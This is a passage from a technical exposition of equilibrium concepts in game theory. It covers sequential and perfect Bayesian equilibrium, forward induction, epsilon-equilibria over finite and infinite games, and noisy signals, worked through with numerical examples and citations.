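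They also offer a simpler way to check such a system. Each history gets a rank, which measures how strongly the players disbelieve it, and a positive probability relative to other histories of the same rank. On receiving a signal, a player keeps only the lowest-ranked histories that fit it and rescales their probabilities. In the investment game, "both invested" has rank 0. If "only A invested" and "neither invested" share a higher rank, with relative probabilities 0.4 and 0.6, C will believe that A invested with probability 0.4 and will not invest. Sequential equilibrium requires "neither invested" to have a higher rank than "only A invested". Under Merotto and Wolitzky's concept, the suspected shock does not affect later play, because players always expect one another to return to their equilibrium strategies.

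Some definitions fall between these positions by restricting what an action can reveal. Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole gave the best-known one in 1991, for finite games in which everyone observes all past actions and the players' private types are independent. Under their conditions, as Watson summarises them, beliefs about a player's type change only in response to that player's own actions, follow Bayes' rule whenever it applies, and treat different players' types as independent. The underlying principle is "no signaling what you don't know". It gives the same answer as consistency for the three firms, since B did not know A's choice and so could not reveal it. The conditions make no difference in the simplest signalling games, where an informed sender moves and a receiver responds. *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games* (2025) notes that every perfect Bayesian equilibrium of these games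 is also a sequential equilibrium.

In the investment game, all three firms invest in any case, so the disagreement is only about what C would do after a surprise. Watson gives an example where beliefs after a surprise determine what actually happens. A state is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A sender who does not know the state chooses a test of it, and a receiver sees the test and its result. The receiver then either declines, for a payoff of 0, or accepts, for a payoff of 1 in state 1 and −2 in state 0. The sender always wants the receiver to accept.

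The sender's best test always reads 1 in state 1, and reads 1 half the time in state 0. After a reading of 1, the receiver believes the state is 1 with probability 0.5/0.75 = ⅔. Accepting is then worth ⅔ − 2 × ⅓ = 0, the same as declining, and the receiver accepts. The receiver accepts with probability 0.75 under this test, compared with 0.5 under a test that fully reveals the state. Yet in one weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium, the sender chooses the fully revealing test. If the sender switched to the better test, the receiver would conclude that the state was surely 0, even after a reading of 1, and would decline. The receiver in effect treats the choice of test as evidence about the state, which the sender never observed.

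Watson's remedy is a condition called plain consistency, which uses no sequences. If a player believes that two parts of the others' behaviour are independent, and a surprise concerns only one of them, the player must still update their belief about the other part by Bayes' rule. The receiver may therefore think anything about why the sender switched tests, but must still calculate the ⅔. Similarly, C must still believe that A invested. Under plain consistency, the sender chooses the better test in every equilibrium of Watson's example.

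None of these conditions affects the two-mode game in its original form. A and B are alternatives in a single choice by a single player, so neither Bayes' rule nor independence determines their relative probability.

### Beliefs that no single conjecture explains

Kreps and Wilson thought that consistent beliefs had another appealing property, structural consistency, which means that a player who receives an unexpected signal can explain it by some alternative conjecture about the strategies the others have been using. Kreps and Ramey (1987), in *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality*, showed by example that consistent beliefs need not have this property. They also found cases where a suitable conjecture exists but conflicts with sequential rationality.

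Milchtaich (2023) explains, in an earlier version of *Agnostic Sequential Rationality*, a game in which one of players 1 and 3 moves before player 2 and the other moves after. Nature picks which of them goes first, with equal probabilities, and no player learns the order. The first mover can quit, which gives players 1 and 3 a payoff of 1 each and player 2 nothing, or proceed. If the first mover proceeds, player 2 can guess who moved first. A correct guess gives player 2 a payoff of 3 and the others nothing, while a wrong guess gives player 2 nothing and the others 3 each. Player 2 can also decline to guess, which gives player 2 a payoff of 2 and the others nothing, though the last player still has a move to make.

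In every Nash equilibrium players 1 and 3 both quit. A first mover who proceeds gets 3 when player 2 guesses wrong, and quitting gives 1, so player 2 must make each guess with probability at most ⅓. Player 2 must therefore decline to guess with probability at least ⅓. Declining is optimal only if player 2, when it is their turn, thinks each order has probability between ⅓ and ⅔, because otherwise one of the guesses is worth more than the 2 from declining.

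Player 2's turn never comes in equilibrium, so this belief needs an explanation. In any single conjecture that produces it, players 1 and 3 must each proceed with positive probability. But one of them has yet to move, and sequential rationality assumes that this player will follow the equilibrium strategy and quit, which contradicts the conjecture used to explain the past.

Kreps and Ramey note that the difficulty disappears if player 2 may average over several conjectures. Player 2 could give probability ½ to "player 1 proceeds and player 3 would quit" and ½ to the reverse. Each conjecture explains the signal with one deviation and implies no further deviations. Sequences of completely mixed strategies give the same result. If players 1 and 3 each proceed with probability 1/k, player 2 thinks the two orders equally likely and expects the last mover to proceed with probability 1/k, which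 goes to zero as k grows.

Milchtaich proves a general version of this defence. An explanation of a signal is minimal if it includes no unnecessary deviations. Every consistent belief is an average of beliefs that come from minimal explanations, and a minimal explanation never implies a later deviation. But averaging makes the other players' behaviour correlated in player 2's beliefs, since player 1 deviates exactly when player 3 does not. Kreps and Ramey observe that someone who accepts this correlation might find other kinds reasonable too, including some that consistency rules out, such as the one in C's suspicion of a common shock.

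### Why would the entrant choose mode B?

Another objection to the threat in the two-mode game concerns the entrant's motives. The entrant's payoff from A minus its payoff from B is (2 − 3f) − (1 − 2f) = 1 − f, so A is strictly better unless the incumbent is certain to fight, in which case the two are equal. An entrant that gives up a sure 0 must expect something better from entering, so it must think a fight is not certain, and it therefore prefers A. An incumbent that sees entry should infer A and accommodate, and an entrant that foresees this will enter. Inferring a player's intentions from its past choices in this way is called forward induction.

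One defence of the equilibrium works only because of the tie at −1. An entrant who is certain of a fight would lose 1 in either mode, so nothing makes one mistake more likely than the other. If the entrant's payoff from fighting in mode B were −2 instead, A would be better whatever the incumbent did. But the entrant staying out and the incumbent fighting would still be a sequential equilibrium with p = 0.8, because the same sequence of strategies would generate that belief. As Milchtaich notes, consistency depends only on the structure of the game, not on the payoffs.

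This permissiveness also matters in applied models. *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (2025) studies a game in which two players repeatedly choose between a safe option and a risky one. In one sequential equilibrium, a player who returns to the safe option after trying the risky one convinces the other that the trial succeeded, even though returning is strictly dominated for a player whose trial succeeded. The paper therefore considers only what it calls reasonable beliefs, under which such a return is not evidence of success.

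Sequential equilibrium can also depend on how a choice is described, as the altered two-mode game shows. If the entrant first decides whether to enter and then picks a mode, sequential rationality makes it pick A, which is strictly better than B. Consistency then requires the incumbent to expect A, so the incumbent accommodates and the entrant enters. The threat survives when the entrant instead chooses among staying out, A and B in one step, even though the entrant's options and payoffs and the incumbent's information are the same.

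Many theorists consider such dependence a defect. Govindan and Wilson (2025), in *Axiomatic Equilibrium Selection in Generic Extensive-Form Games*, require that adding strategically irrelevant strategies or players leave a game's solutions unchanged. They compare violations to framing effects, in which people respond differently to the same information when it is presented differently. Two of their axioms impose this requirement, and a third imposes backward induction. They prove that, in games without coincidental ties in payoffs, any solution concept satisfying all three must select outcomes that are strategically stable, in a sense that Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens introduced in 1986 and Mertens later strengthened.

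Roughly, a stable set of equilibria must have an equilibrium nearby after every small perturbation of the strategies, whereas a sequential equilibrium needs only one favourable sequence. The threat in the two-mode game fails this test. Suppose the entrant must choose A with probability at least 0.01 and B with probability at least 0.0001. It chooses B only as often as it must, because it prefers to stay out if the incumbent is certain to fight and prefers A otherwise. A firm that enters has therefore very probably chosen A, so the incumbent accommodates. Govindan and Wilson say that checking stability in applications is "a forbidding task". They suggest that eliminating dominated strategies and applying forward induction will often narrow the candidates enough.

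Forward induction assumes that the entrant is rational even though it has done something the equilibrium rules out. *Backward Induction, Normal Form Perfection and Explicable Equilibria* (Reny, 1992) raises a related problem for sequential rationality. Some parts of a game can be reached only if a player has already violated sequential rationality, and it is hard to justify assuming sequentially rational behaviour there. Reny proposes a weaker requirement. Rejecting the incumbent's threat in the simple entry game does not require this assumption, because the incumbent moves last and does better by accommodating, whatever it thinks of the entrant's reasoning. In the two-mode game, the incumbent must interpret the entrant's behaviour, and an entrant prone to mistakes might choose B.

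If the entrant stays out, nobody observes the incumbent's reply, so it is hard to find evidence of what the incumbent would have done or thought. *Structural Rationality in Dynamic Games* (Siniscalchi, 2022) makes the general point that, under sequential rationality, we cannot use observed play to test assumptions about what players would do or believe at signals they do not expect. The paper proposes another criterion, structural rationality, which implies Reny's weaker requirement and makes some of these assumptions testable.

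### Beliefs the theorist does not choose

Milchtaich's 2026 paper uses agnostic sequential equilibrium, which requires the strategies to form a sequential equilibrium with every consistent belief, so no particular belief has to be chosen. The threat in the two-mode game fails this test because p = 0 is consistent with staying out, and fighting is a mistake under that belief. The strategies in which the entrant chooses A and the incumbent accommodates pass, because the incumbent's signal then occurs for certain and Bayes' rule determines the belief.

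Unlike sequential equilibria, agnostic ones do not always exist. Milchtaich describes a game in which the incumbent has the same payoffs as in the two-mode game, but the entrant gets 2 from accommodation and 0 from a fight in either mode. If staying out is worth more than 2, the entrant will stay out. The incumbent has no reply to entry that is best under every belief, so there is no agnostic equilibrium. Milchtaich instead specifies only that the entrant stays out and leaves the incumbent's reply open. This fully determines the outcome without an arbitrary claim about what the incumbent would do.

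Other recent work extends the older definitions to games with infinitely many actions. A player with a continuum of actions, such as all prices between 0 and 1, cannot give each one positive probability. So Flesch and colleagues replace completely mixed strategies with a generalised sequence of strategies that eventually covers every set of actions to which any available strategy gives positive probability. Their definition coincides with Selten's when there are finitely many actions. *Sequential Equilibria in a Class of Infinite Extensive Form Games* (Greinecker, Meier and Podczeck, 2026) extends sequential equilibrium to games where information varies continuously with past actions. This class excludes games where an incumbent observes exactly which price an entrant has picked from a continuum, but includes games where the incumbent observes the price with suitable noise.

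*The Price of Anarchy in Markets for Lemons* (2026) adapts the idea to a market in which a proposer quotes a price for an asset and a receiver, who has a private signal, infers the asset's value from the quote. After a price that the proposer never quotes in equilibrium, the receiver's beliefs must come from Bayes' rule along one sequence of perturbed quotes. The receiver must use the same sequence for every private signal, so they cannot explain the unexpected price in one way after good news and in an unrelated way after bad news.

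Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman (2026) present a scalable method for finding a perfect Bayesian equilibrium of any two-player game with imperfect information. They use Giacomo Bonanno's 2011 definition, whose consistency condition comes from the logical theory of how to revise beliefs when new information contradicts them.

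## Rare signals and signals drawn from a continuum

The threat in the entry game does not lower the incumbent's ex-ante expected utility because entry has probability zero. A similar but milder problem arises when a signal has a small positive probability and players accept nearly the best payoff. In an ε-Nash equilibrium, no player can raise their ex-ante expected utility by more than ε, a small positive number, by changing their own strategy.

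Suppose an alarm sounds in a power plant with probability 0.001, and the operator plans to ignore it. Once the alarm sounds, ignoring it gives the operator 5 less expected utility than responding. The plan therefore lowers ex ante expected utility by 0.001 × 5 = 0.005. If the ex ante test allows a loss of up to ε = 0.01, the plan passes despite the interim loss of 5.

More generally, a better continuation after a signal z raises ex-ante utility by P(z|b) times the interim gain. An ε-Nash equilibrium therefore guarantees only that the interim gain is at most ε/P(z|b), which is 10 for the alarm. When ε is zero, players cannot gain by changing their continuation after any signal with positive probability.

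Theorists still need approximate optimality, because exact optima do not always exist. If a player must name a number below 1 and then earns that number, there is always a better choice. Modellers may also be unsure of the payoffs they have written down, which gives them little reason to require exact maximization.

### Cooperating for a hundred rounds

Averaging payoffs over time can hide a mistake, just as averaging over signals does. Suppose two players play a prisoner's dilemma 100 times and see each other's past choices. In each round, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A player's payoff for the whole game is the average over the 100 rounds.

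Both players defect in round 100, so neither has a reason to cooperate in round 99, and so on back to round 1. In the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, they always defect and earn 1 on average.

Now suppose each player cooperates until somebody defects, and defects from then on. The best deviation against this strategy is to defect only in round 100, which earns 5 instead of 3 and so raises the average payoff by 0.02 per round. Defecting in round 99 earns 5 and then 1, the same total as cooperating twice, and defecting any earlier lowers the total. If ε is at least 0.02, these strategies form an ε-Nash equilibrium in which both players cooperate to the end and earn an average of 3 per round.

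Over n rounds the gain is 2/n, so for any positive ε a long enough game allows full cooperation. Roy Radner made this point about an industry in *Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite lives* (1980). Firms that accept nearly optimal responses can sustain collusion for a long time even if they all know when the industry will end.

Play reaches round 100 with probability one, so it isn't a rare event. A player who cooperates there gives up 2, which looks like 0.02 only because the ex-ante calculation averages it over 100 rounds. *Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria* (Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson, 2003) therefore distinguishes two standards. In an ex ante perfect ε-equilibrium, each player's strategy is within ε of the best after every history, but the shortfall is measured from the start of the game, after any discounting or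 averaging. In a contemporaneous perfect ε-equilibrium, it is measured at the moment of deviation.

Under the contemporaneous standard, players who do not randomise must defect in every round if ε is below 1. Both defect in round 100 because defecting there gains 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector. The same argument then applies to round 99 and to each earlier round.

Radner also considered an intermediate standard, in which a player who is about to deviate averages the gain over the rounds that remain. Suppose both players plan to cooperate through round 81 and defect afterwards. A player who defects in round 81 instead gains 2, or 0.1 per round over the 20 remaining rounds. With ε = 0.1, they can cooperate for 81 rounds but no longer.

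The order in which we fix the length and ε matters. In the 100-round game, even the ex-ante standard rules out cooperation once ε is below 0.01, because a gain of 1 in one round is then more than the standard allows. Mailath and colleagues prove that in any finite game, for small enough ε, the pure-strategy equilibria are the same under both standards and are the subgame-perfect ones.

This equivalence can fail if the game has no last period. In one of their examples, a single player can stop at any time and pay 1, or never stop and pay nothing. Suppose the player discounts each period by a factor of 0.9 and plans to stop in period 44. Discounted to period 0, the payment costs 0.9⁴⁴, or just under 0.01, so the plan passes the ex-ante test with ε = 0.01, but in period 44 the payment costs 1. For any smaller positive ε, a plan to stop late enough also passes.

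Mailath and colleagues argue that the contemporaneous standard is the right one for an analyst who may have the payoffs slightly wrong. If the true game has nearly the same payoffs as the model, each subgame-perfect equilibrium of the true game is a contemporaneous perfect ε-equilibrium of the model. Cooperating in round 100 can be part of an ex ante perfect ε-equilibrium, but no slight error in the payoffs would make it optimal.

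### Nearly optimal after every signal

Myerson and Reny apply the same idea to signals. Their conditional ε-equilibrium requires, for every player i, every stage and every set Z of signals at that stage with positive probability, that

Uᵢ(cᵢ, b₋ᵢ|Z) ≤ Uᵢ(b|Z) + ε

for every strategy cᵢ that agrees with bᵢ before that stage. Choosing Z to be all the signals at a stage gives the ε-Nash condition, so every conditional ε-equilibrium is also an ε-Nash equilibrium. The reverse is false, because the plan to ignore the alarm fails whenever ε is below 5.

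The definition still does not restrict behaviour at signals with probability zero. In a finite game, completely mixed strategies avoid this problem, and Myerson and Reny use them to define sequential equilibrium without beliefs. If all of nature's states have positive probability, a strategy profile b is part of a sequential equilibrium if and only if, for every positive ε, there are completely mixed conditional ε-equilibria arbitrarily close to b.

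In the simple entry game, an incumbent that fights with probability f loses 2f conditional on entry. If f is near 1, the loss is near 2, so no completely mixed conditional ε-equilibrium with a small ε lies close to the threat to fight.

In the game with two modes of entry, suppose the entrant follows the earlier sequence, choosing A with probability 0.2/k and B with probability 0.8/k, and the incumbent fights with probability 1 − 1/k. After entry, fighting gives the incumbent 0.6 more than accommodating, so the incumbent loses 0.6/k by accommodating with probability 1/k. When k is at least 3, the entrant does best by staying out and loses less than 1/k by sometimes entering. With k = 100, the strategies form a conditional 0.01-equilibrium, and as k grows, they get as close as we like to "stay out" and "fight". The threat to fight is therefore part of a sequential equilibrium.

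Myerson and Reny give the proof in their *Supplement to “Perfect Conditional ε-Equilibria of Multi-Stage Games”* (2020). Suppose b is part of a sequential equilibrium. The equilibrium's beliefs come from a sequence of completely mixed strategies that converges to b. Along this sequence, interim utilities approach values at which no deviation from b is profitable, so the gain from any deviation eventually falls below ε.

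For the other direction, suppose a sequence of completely mixed conditional ε-equilibria converges to b as ε goes to zero. Bayes' rule gives the beliefs at each step. In a finite game these beliefs are a finite list of numbers between 0 and 1, so some subsequence converges. The limit beliefs are consistent with b because they are limits of the beliefs that Bayes' rule gives along this sequence. The inequality holds at every step, so letting ε go to zero shows that b is sequentially rational given the limit beliefs.

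Greinecker and colleagues show that the theorem's assumption of complete mixing can be weakened to every signal having positive probability, since a slight further perturbation can then give every action positive probability too.

### What goes wrong with infinitely many actions

Suppose a firm can charge any price between 0 and 1. At most ten prices can each have probability 0.1 or more, at most a hundred can have 0.01 or more, and so on. We could therefore list all the prices with positive probability, but no list can contain every number between 0 and 1, so any strategy leaves most prices with probability zero. For the same reason, a state that nature draws uniformly from an interval takes each value with probability zero.

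Replacing the interval with a fine grid and solving the finite game can give a badly wrong answer, as an example from Myerson and Reny shows. Nature draws θ, which is 1 with probability ¼ and 2 with probability ¾. Player 1 does not see θ and chooses a number x from 0 to 1. Player 2 sees only x^θ and then guesses θ. Player 2 earns 1 for a correct guess, and player 1 earns 1 if player 2 guesses 1.

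Suppose player 1 must choose x in whole hundredths. If player 1 chooses 0.99, player 2 sees 0.99 when θ is 1 and 0.9801 when θ is 2. No number on the grid squares to 0.99, so a player 2 who sees 0.99 knows that θ is 1 and guesses 1. Player 1 can therefore earn at least ¼, and a finer grid gives the same result. In the original game, player 1 could choose the square root of 0.99, which would produce the signal 0.99 when θ is 2. If player 2 always took 0.99 as proof that θ was 1, player 1 would earn at least ¾. Myerson and Reny show that player 1 earns 0 in every Nash equilibrium of the original game, so the grid creates a signal that reveals θ where the original game has none.

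Flesch and colleagues describe the opposite failure in another game, where a completely mixed Nash equilibrium is not the limit of solutions to any finite approximation. Myerson and Reny therefore work directly with the infinite game.

#### Perturbing only the players

Kreps and Wilson perturbed the players' strategies but not nature's probabilities. In another of Myerson and Reny's examples, perturbing only the strategies eliminates every equilibrium. Player 1 either stays silent, for a payoff of 1, or sends a number x between 0 and 1, for a payoff of −x. Player 2 sees x if player 1 sends it, and otherwise sees a number that nature draws uniformly between 0 and 1. Player 2 then bets on whether player 1 or nature chose the number, without being told which.

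| Player 2's bet | Player 1 sent x | Player 1 was silent |
|---|---|---|
| "player 1 sent it" | x + ½ | −½ |
| "nature drew it" | −(x + ½) | ½ |

Player 1 does better by staying silent whatever player 2 does, so player 2 should bet on nature and earn ½. Suppose we test player 2's bet at the signal 0.37 by giving that signal positive probability. Nature draws exactly 0.37 with probability zero, so the signal can have positive probability only if player 1 sometimes sends it. After seeing 0.37, player 2 must then conclude that player 1 sent it, and bet on player 1. The same argument applies to every number, so player 2 must always bet on player 1. But player 1 is silent, so this strategy earns −½ instead of ½ and is not even an ε-Nash equilibrium when ε is below 1.

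Before seeing the number, player 2 is certain that player 1 is silent, but after seeing any number, player 2 is certain that player 1 is not silent. This cannot happen with finitely many signals. No average of the interim beliefs can equal the ex-ante belief, so the argument that the ex-ante and interim valuations agree no longer applies.

#### Testing only open sets

Another approach keeps nature's probabilities fixed and requires the players' strategies only to have full support. A strategy has full support if it gives positive probability to every nonempty open set of actions, such as every small interval of prices. Such strategies exist even when completely mixed ones do not, and one can require them to form a conditional ε-equilibrium.

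Myerson and Reny show that this requirement is too weak. In their example, nature draws θ uniformly between 0 and 1. Player 1 sees θ and chooses x, then player 2 sees θ and x and chooses y. Both players earn 1 if all three numbers are equal and 0 otherwise. They can earn 1 by copying θ.

But suppose both players ignore what they see and choose uniformly between 0 and 1. Player 1 cannot gain by copying θ, because player 2 will match it with probability zero. Player 2 would gain by copying θ if x were equal to θ, but that event has probability zero, so player 2 cannot gain by deviating on any set of signals with positive probability. The strategies have full support and pass the test for every ε, but the payoff is 0.

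One defence is that players' hands may tremble. If player 1 aims at θ but lands somewhere within a tiny distance of it, the exact match has probability zero however hard player 1 tries, so player 2's failure to respond to it is irrelevant. Myerson and Reny prove a general theorem along these lines, but they find trembles unsatisfactory as a general solution because some player then cannot even approximately optimise.

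The same problem can arise without a jump in payoffs like the one in this game, from 0 to 1 at an exact match. Myerson and Reny (2018) give an example in slides for *Perfect conditional ε-equilibria of multi-stage games*. Player 1 chooses x between 0 and 1, and player 2 sees x and then chooses y between 0 and 1. Both want to hide θ, which is 1 or −1 with equal probability, from player 3, who sees θ(x + y) and guesses θ. If players 1 and 2 both choose 0, player 3 sees 0 and learns nothing. But if player 2 chooses y uniformly whatever x is, player 3 learns θ with probability 1, so choosing x = 0 does not help player 1. Player 2's reply to x = 0 goes untested because that signal has probability zero.

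### Perturbing players and nature together

Myerson and Reny's solution is to perturb nature as well, and to replace sequences with nets. A net is a generalised sequence in which two members need not be ordered relative to each other, but for any two there must be a member that comes after both.

For example, suppose each member of the net has a label (n, F), where n is a positive whole number and F is a finite list of prices. The label (m, G) comes after (n, F) if m ≥ n and G includes every price in F. Suppose a firm's strategy is to always charge 0.5. The member labelled (n, F) follows this strategy with probability 1 − 1/n and otherwise picks a price uniformly at random from F. With n = 100 and F = {0.1, 0.2, 0.7}, the firm charges 0.5 with probability 0.99 and each of the listed prices with probability 1/300.

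No single member gives every price positive probability, but each gives positive probability to every price on its list, and later members keep those prices on their lists. As n grows, the members get arbitrarily close to the original strategy. Myerson and Reny perturb nature's probabilities in a similar way and require only that almost every state eventually receive positive probability, so a modeller can keep the probability of an impossible state at zero.

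A strategy combination b is a perfect conditional ε-equilibrium if there is such a net, converging to b and to nature's true probabilities, in which every member is a conditional ε-equilibrium under its own perturbed version of nature. The slides state this in terms of signals. For any finite set of signals outside a set that has probability zero whatever the players do, strategies and nature can be perturbed by arbitrarily little so that every signal in the finite set has positive probability and the perturbed strategies form a conditional ε-equilibrium.

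This repairs the game with the silent player. Suppose we want to test the nine signals 0.1, 0.2, …, 0.9. Nature draws from these nine numbers with probability 0.01, and player 1 sends one of them at random with probability 0.0001. A player 2 who sees 0.5 now thinks player 1 sent it with probability 0.0001/0.0101, or about 1%, and rightly bets on nature.

The definition also removes the bad equilibrium of the copying game. For almost every θ, the history in which player 1 copies θ eventually has positive probability. Player 2 knows exactly what has happened there, so must copy θ with probability at least 1 − ε. Player 1 can therefore earn nearly 1 by copying θ. Myerson and Reny prove more generally that every perfect conditional ε-equilibrium is a subgame-perfect ε-equilibrium, apart from subgames that have probability zero whatever the players do. In finite games, the limits of these equilibria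 as ε goes to zero are exactly the sequential equilibrium strategies.

#### Freedom to perturb nature

A modeller who perturbs nature's moves may not want to allow every perturbation. Suppose nature draws θ₁ and θ₂ independently and uniformly between −1 and 3. Player 1 sees θ₁ and chooses x = 1 or x = −1. Player 2 sees x and chooses y = 1 or y = −1. Player 1 earns xy and player 2 earns θ₂y. Neither player learns anything about θ₂, which has mean 1, so player 2 should choose y = 1 and player 1 should choose x = 1.

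Yet for every ε there is a perfect conditional ε-equilibrium in which player 1 chooses −1 for every θ₁ except exactly −1, and player 2 always chooses the opposite of x. Player 1 then earns −1 and cannot do better. The perturbation that supports this equilibrium gives a small probability to the event that both of nature's numbers are −1. When player 2 sees x = 1, they infer that θ₁ is −1, and therefore that θ₂ is −1 too, and choose y = −1. Player 2 can infer this even though the two numbers are independent, because independence does not determine probabilities conditional on an event of probability zero.

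In response, Myerson and Reny include the permitted perturbations in the description of the game. In their standard choice, each of nature's numbers changes rarely, independently of the others, and only to a nearby value. Observing θ₁ then gives no information about θ₂, which rules out the odd equilibrium.

#### Beliefs that do not add up

Stating the beliefs that a net generates and then checking sequential rationality in the usual way might seem simpler, but it fails in an example in the supplement. Nature draws θ strictly between 0 and 1. Player 1 sees θ and decides whether to enter. If player 1 enters, player 2, who does not see θ, can decline to play by choosing 0 or can name a positive number below 1. Both players do well if that number is at least θ.

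Under any ordinary probability distribution for θ, player 2 can name a number so close to 1 that it almost certainly reaches θ. Player 2 should do so, and player 1 should enter. But a net can generate a belief, in the limit, that θ is above 0.9 with probability one, above 0.99 with probability one, and so on for every number below 1. Given this belief, any number player 2 names is certain to fall short. Player 2 then declines, player 1 stays out, and both earn 0.

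Such a belief is only finitely additive. It gives probability zero to each of the intervals from 0 to 0.9, 0.9 to 0.99, 0.99 to 0.999, and so on, yet together these intervals cover every possible θ. The strategies pass the test for sequential rationality but are not a perfect conditional ε-equilibrium when ε is small, because each member of the net uses countably additive probabilities, under which player 2 can always do better by naming a number near 1.

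### When strategies have no limit

In a finite game, letting ε go to zero gives exactly optimal strategies, but an infinite game may have none. Greinecker and colleagues illustrate this with a two-player game. Ann chooses a number a between 0 and 1 while Bob chooses b, either 0 or 1. Ann then sees the product a × b and guesses the value of b. She loses a, plus a further 1 if she guesses wrong, in which case Bob gains 1.

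If Ann chooses a = 0.001, she sees 0.001 when Bob has chosen 1 and 0 when he has chosen 0. She therefore always guesses right and pays only 0.001, but she would rather pay 0.0005 or any smaller positive amount. If she chooses 0, she sees 0 whatever Bob does. Bob can then make her guess wrong half the time by choosing 0 and 1 with equal probability, so she would do better to pay a little. The game therefore has no Nash equilibrium.

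Approximate equilibria are easy to find. If Bob chooses 0 or 1 with equal probability and Ann pays 0.001 and guesses right, Ann's payoff is within 0.001 of the best she could get, and Bob earns 0 whatever he chooses. As Ann's payment shrinks, the distribution over outcomes approaches one in which Ann pays nothing, Bob is equally likely to choose 0 or 1, and Ann always guesses right. No strategies produce this distribution, because Ann has no information about Bob's choice if she pays nothing.

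Myerson and Reny call this strategic entanglement. Later players use fine details of earlier play to coordinate their actions, and this coordination persists in the limit even though the details vanish. The problem can arise even when payoffs are continuous and action sets are closed intervals. In 1995, Christopher Harris, Philip Reny and Arthur Robson gave an example of such a game, with two stages and no subgame-perfect equilibrium. Adding a public random signal between stages can restore the existence of an equilibrium, but it can also add equilibria that are not even approximate equilibria of the original game.

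Myerson and Reny therefore take limits of distributions over outcomes instead of limits of strategies. A perfect conditional equilibrium distribution is the limit, as ε goes to zero, of the distributions that perfect conditional ε-equilibria produce. It gives each player an expected payoff, even if no strategies generate it. Myerson and Reny prove that such a distribution exists in every "regular projective game", where each signal consists of some earlier actions and some components of nature's earlier states. Payoffs must also be continuous, and nature's probabilities must have continuous densities that do not fall gradually to zero. Every finite game satisfies these conditions, and Harsanyi's games of incomplete information, signalling games and finitely repeated games can satisfy them too.

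The limit distribution may be only finitely additive, but in most applications a countably additive probability distribution gives the same expected value for every continuous payoff function.

### Signals with noise

Greinecker and colleagues trace these pathologies to sudden changes in information. If Ann pays 0.001 she learns everything, and if she pays 0 she learns nothing. Their alternative rules out such jumps by requiring that, after any history, the signal has a density relative to a fixed distribution of signals, and that this density varies continuously with past actions. A small change in anyone's action then changes the probabilities of signals only a little.

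Suppose Ann sees a × b plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. If Bob randomises equally, Ann's best payment is about 0.235, and she should guess 1 when her reading exceeds half that. She guesses wrong 12% of the time, and her payoff is about −0.355. Bob succeeds 12% of the time with either choice, so he is willing to randomise. The game therefore now has an exact equilibrium. If the standard deviation is 0.01, Ann pays about 0.05 and guesses wrong less than 1% of the time.

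Fabbri and Moroni (2024), in *Dynamic Games with Noisy Informational Asymmetries*, had already shown that any amount of suitable noise in players' private signals restores equilibrium in a broad class of games with countably many actions. Greinecker and colleagues adapt the noise assumption to a continuum of actions.

Continuity also makes testing open sets of actions workable. If signals and payoffs respond smoothly to actions, a mistake after one action loses nearly as much utility after neighbouring actions, so a test on an open set around that action detects it. Greinecker and colleagues call a set of information "strategically relevant" if some strategies reach it with positive probability and it leaves room for variation in every past action it records. A sequential equilibrium in their sense is a limit of strategies that reach every such set with positive probability and, for every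 positive ε, are eventually ε-optimal at each one. Such an equilibrium always exists in their class of games. The definition uses actual strategies and ordinary probabilities, and it does not perturb nature.

The class excludes perfect observation of a choice from a continuum, so it excludes a standard signalling game in which the receiver sees the sender's exact choice from an interval. Each perfectly observed action needs a signal with positive probability in the fixed distribution, and only countably many signals can have positive probability. The definition also provides no beliefs in the limit, so one cannot defend or criticise an equilibrium by asking whether its beliefs are plausible, as Kreps and Wilson hoped one could.

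#### Does a leader keep its advantage?

A game between two firms shows why behaviour at signals of probability zero still matters when there is noise. The firms produce the same good at no cost, and the price is 12 minus their total output. If they choose simultaneously, each produces 4 and earns 16. If one firm moves first and the other sees its choice, the leader produces 6, the follower's best reply is to produce 3, and the leader earns 18.

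Kyle Bagwell argued in 1995 that this advantage is fragile. Suppose the follower sees the leader's output with slight noise, and the leader is certain to produce 6. If noise could explain the reading, the follower still believes the output is 6 and produces 3. The leader can then cut its output to 5.9, which the follower will mostly fail to notice, and earn about 18.3. An output of 4 is the only one from which the leader cannot gain by such a change. Giovanni Maggi found in 1999 that when the noise is bounded, the leader produces the simultaneous-move quantity in every Nash equilibrium without randomisation.

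But this equilibrium can depend on an irrational reply. If the noise is never larger than 0.1, a follower who reads 6 knows that the leader produced between 5.9 and 6.1, and should produce about 3. Nash equilibrium does not require this reply, because the reading has probability zero in equilibrium. Greinecker and colleagues' sequential equilibrium does require it, and they prove that with small enough noise the leader earns close to 18 or more in every such equilibrium. The leader must then randomise, which gives the follower a reason to use the reading.

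### An approximate equilibrium ex ante but not interim

Harsanyi's games have the same difficulty when there is a continuum of types. Hellman and Levy (2021), in *Equilibria existence in Bayesian games*, distinguish two definitions of approximate equilibrium. In a Bayesian ε-equilibrium, no type can gain more than ε by deviating, except for a set of types with probability zero. In a Harsanyi ε-equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε on average over all their types. The two coincide when ε is zero. With finitely or countably many states, an exact equilibrium always exists, so the choice of definition hardly matters.

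Both definitions require measurable strategies, which are regular enough for expected payoffs to be defined. In 2003 Robert Simon constructed a three-player game with a continuum of states that has no exact measurable equilibrium. However, that game doesn't separate the two definitions. *A Game with No Bayesian Approximate Equilibria* (Hellman, 2012) reports that, according to Simon, the game has ε-equilibria for every positive ε.

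Hellman's own two-player game does separate them. Nature draws an infinite sequence of plus and minus signs by flipping a fair coin. It also draws a level, which is 1 with probability ½, 2 with probability ¼, and so on. One player is active at odd levels and the other at even levels, and the inactive player earns 0. At level k, the active player's signal is the number k and the whole sequence. The inactive player's signal is the number k + 1 and the sequence without its first sign.

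A player with a given signal therefore can't tell whether they are active at that level, inactive one level below with a hidden first sign of plus, or inactive there with a hidden first sign of minus. The player considers these three possibilities equally likely. Each player chooses U or D, and the active player's payoff depends on the first sign.

| First sign and active player's choice | Other player chooses U | Other player chooses D |
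|---|---|---|
| plus, U | 1 | 0 |
| plus, D | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| minus, U | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| minus, D | 1 | 0 |

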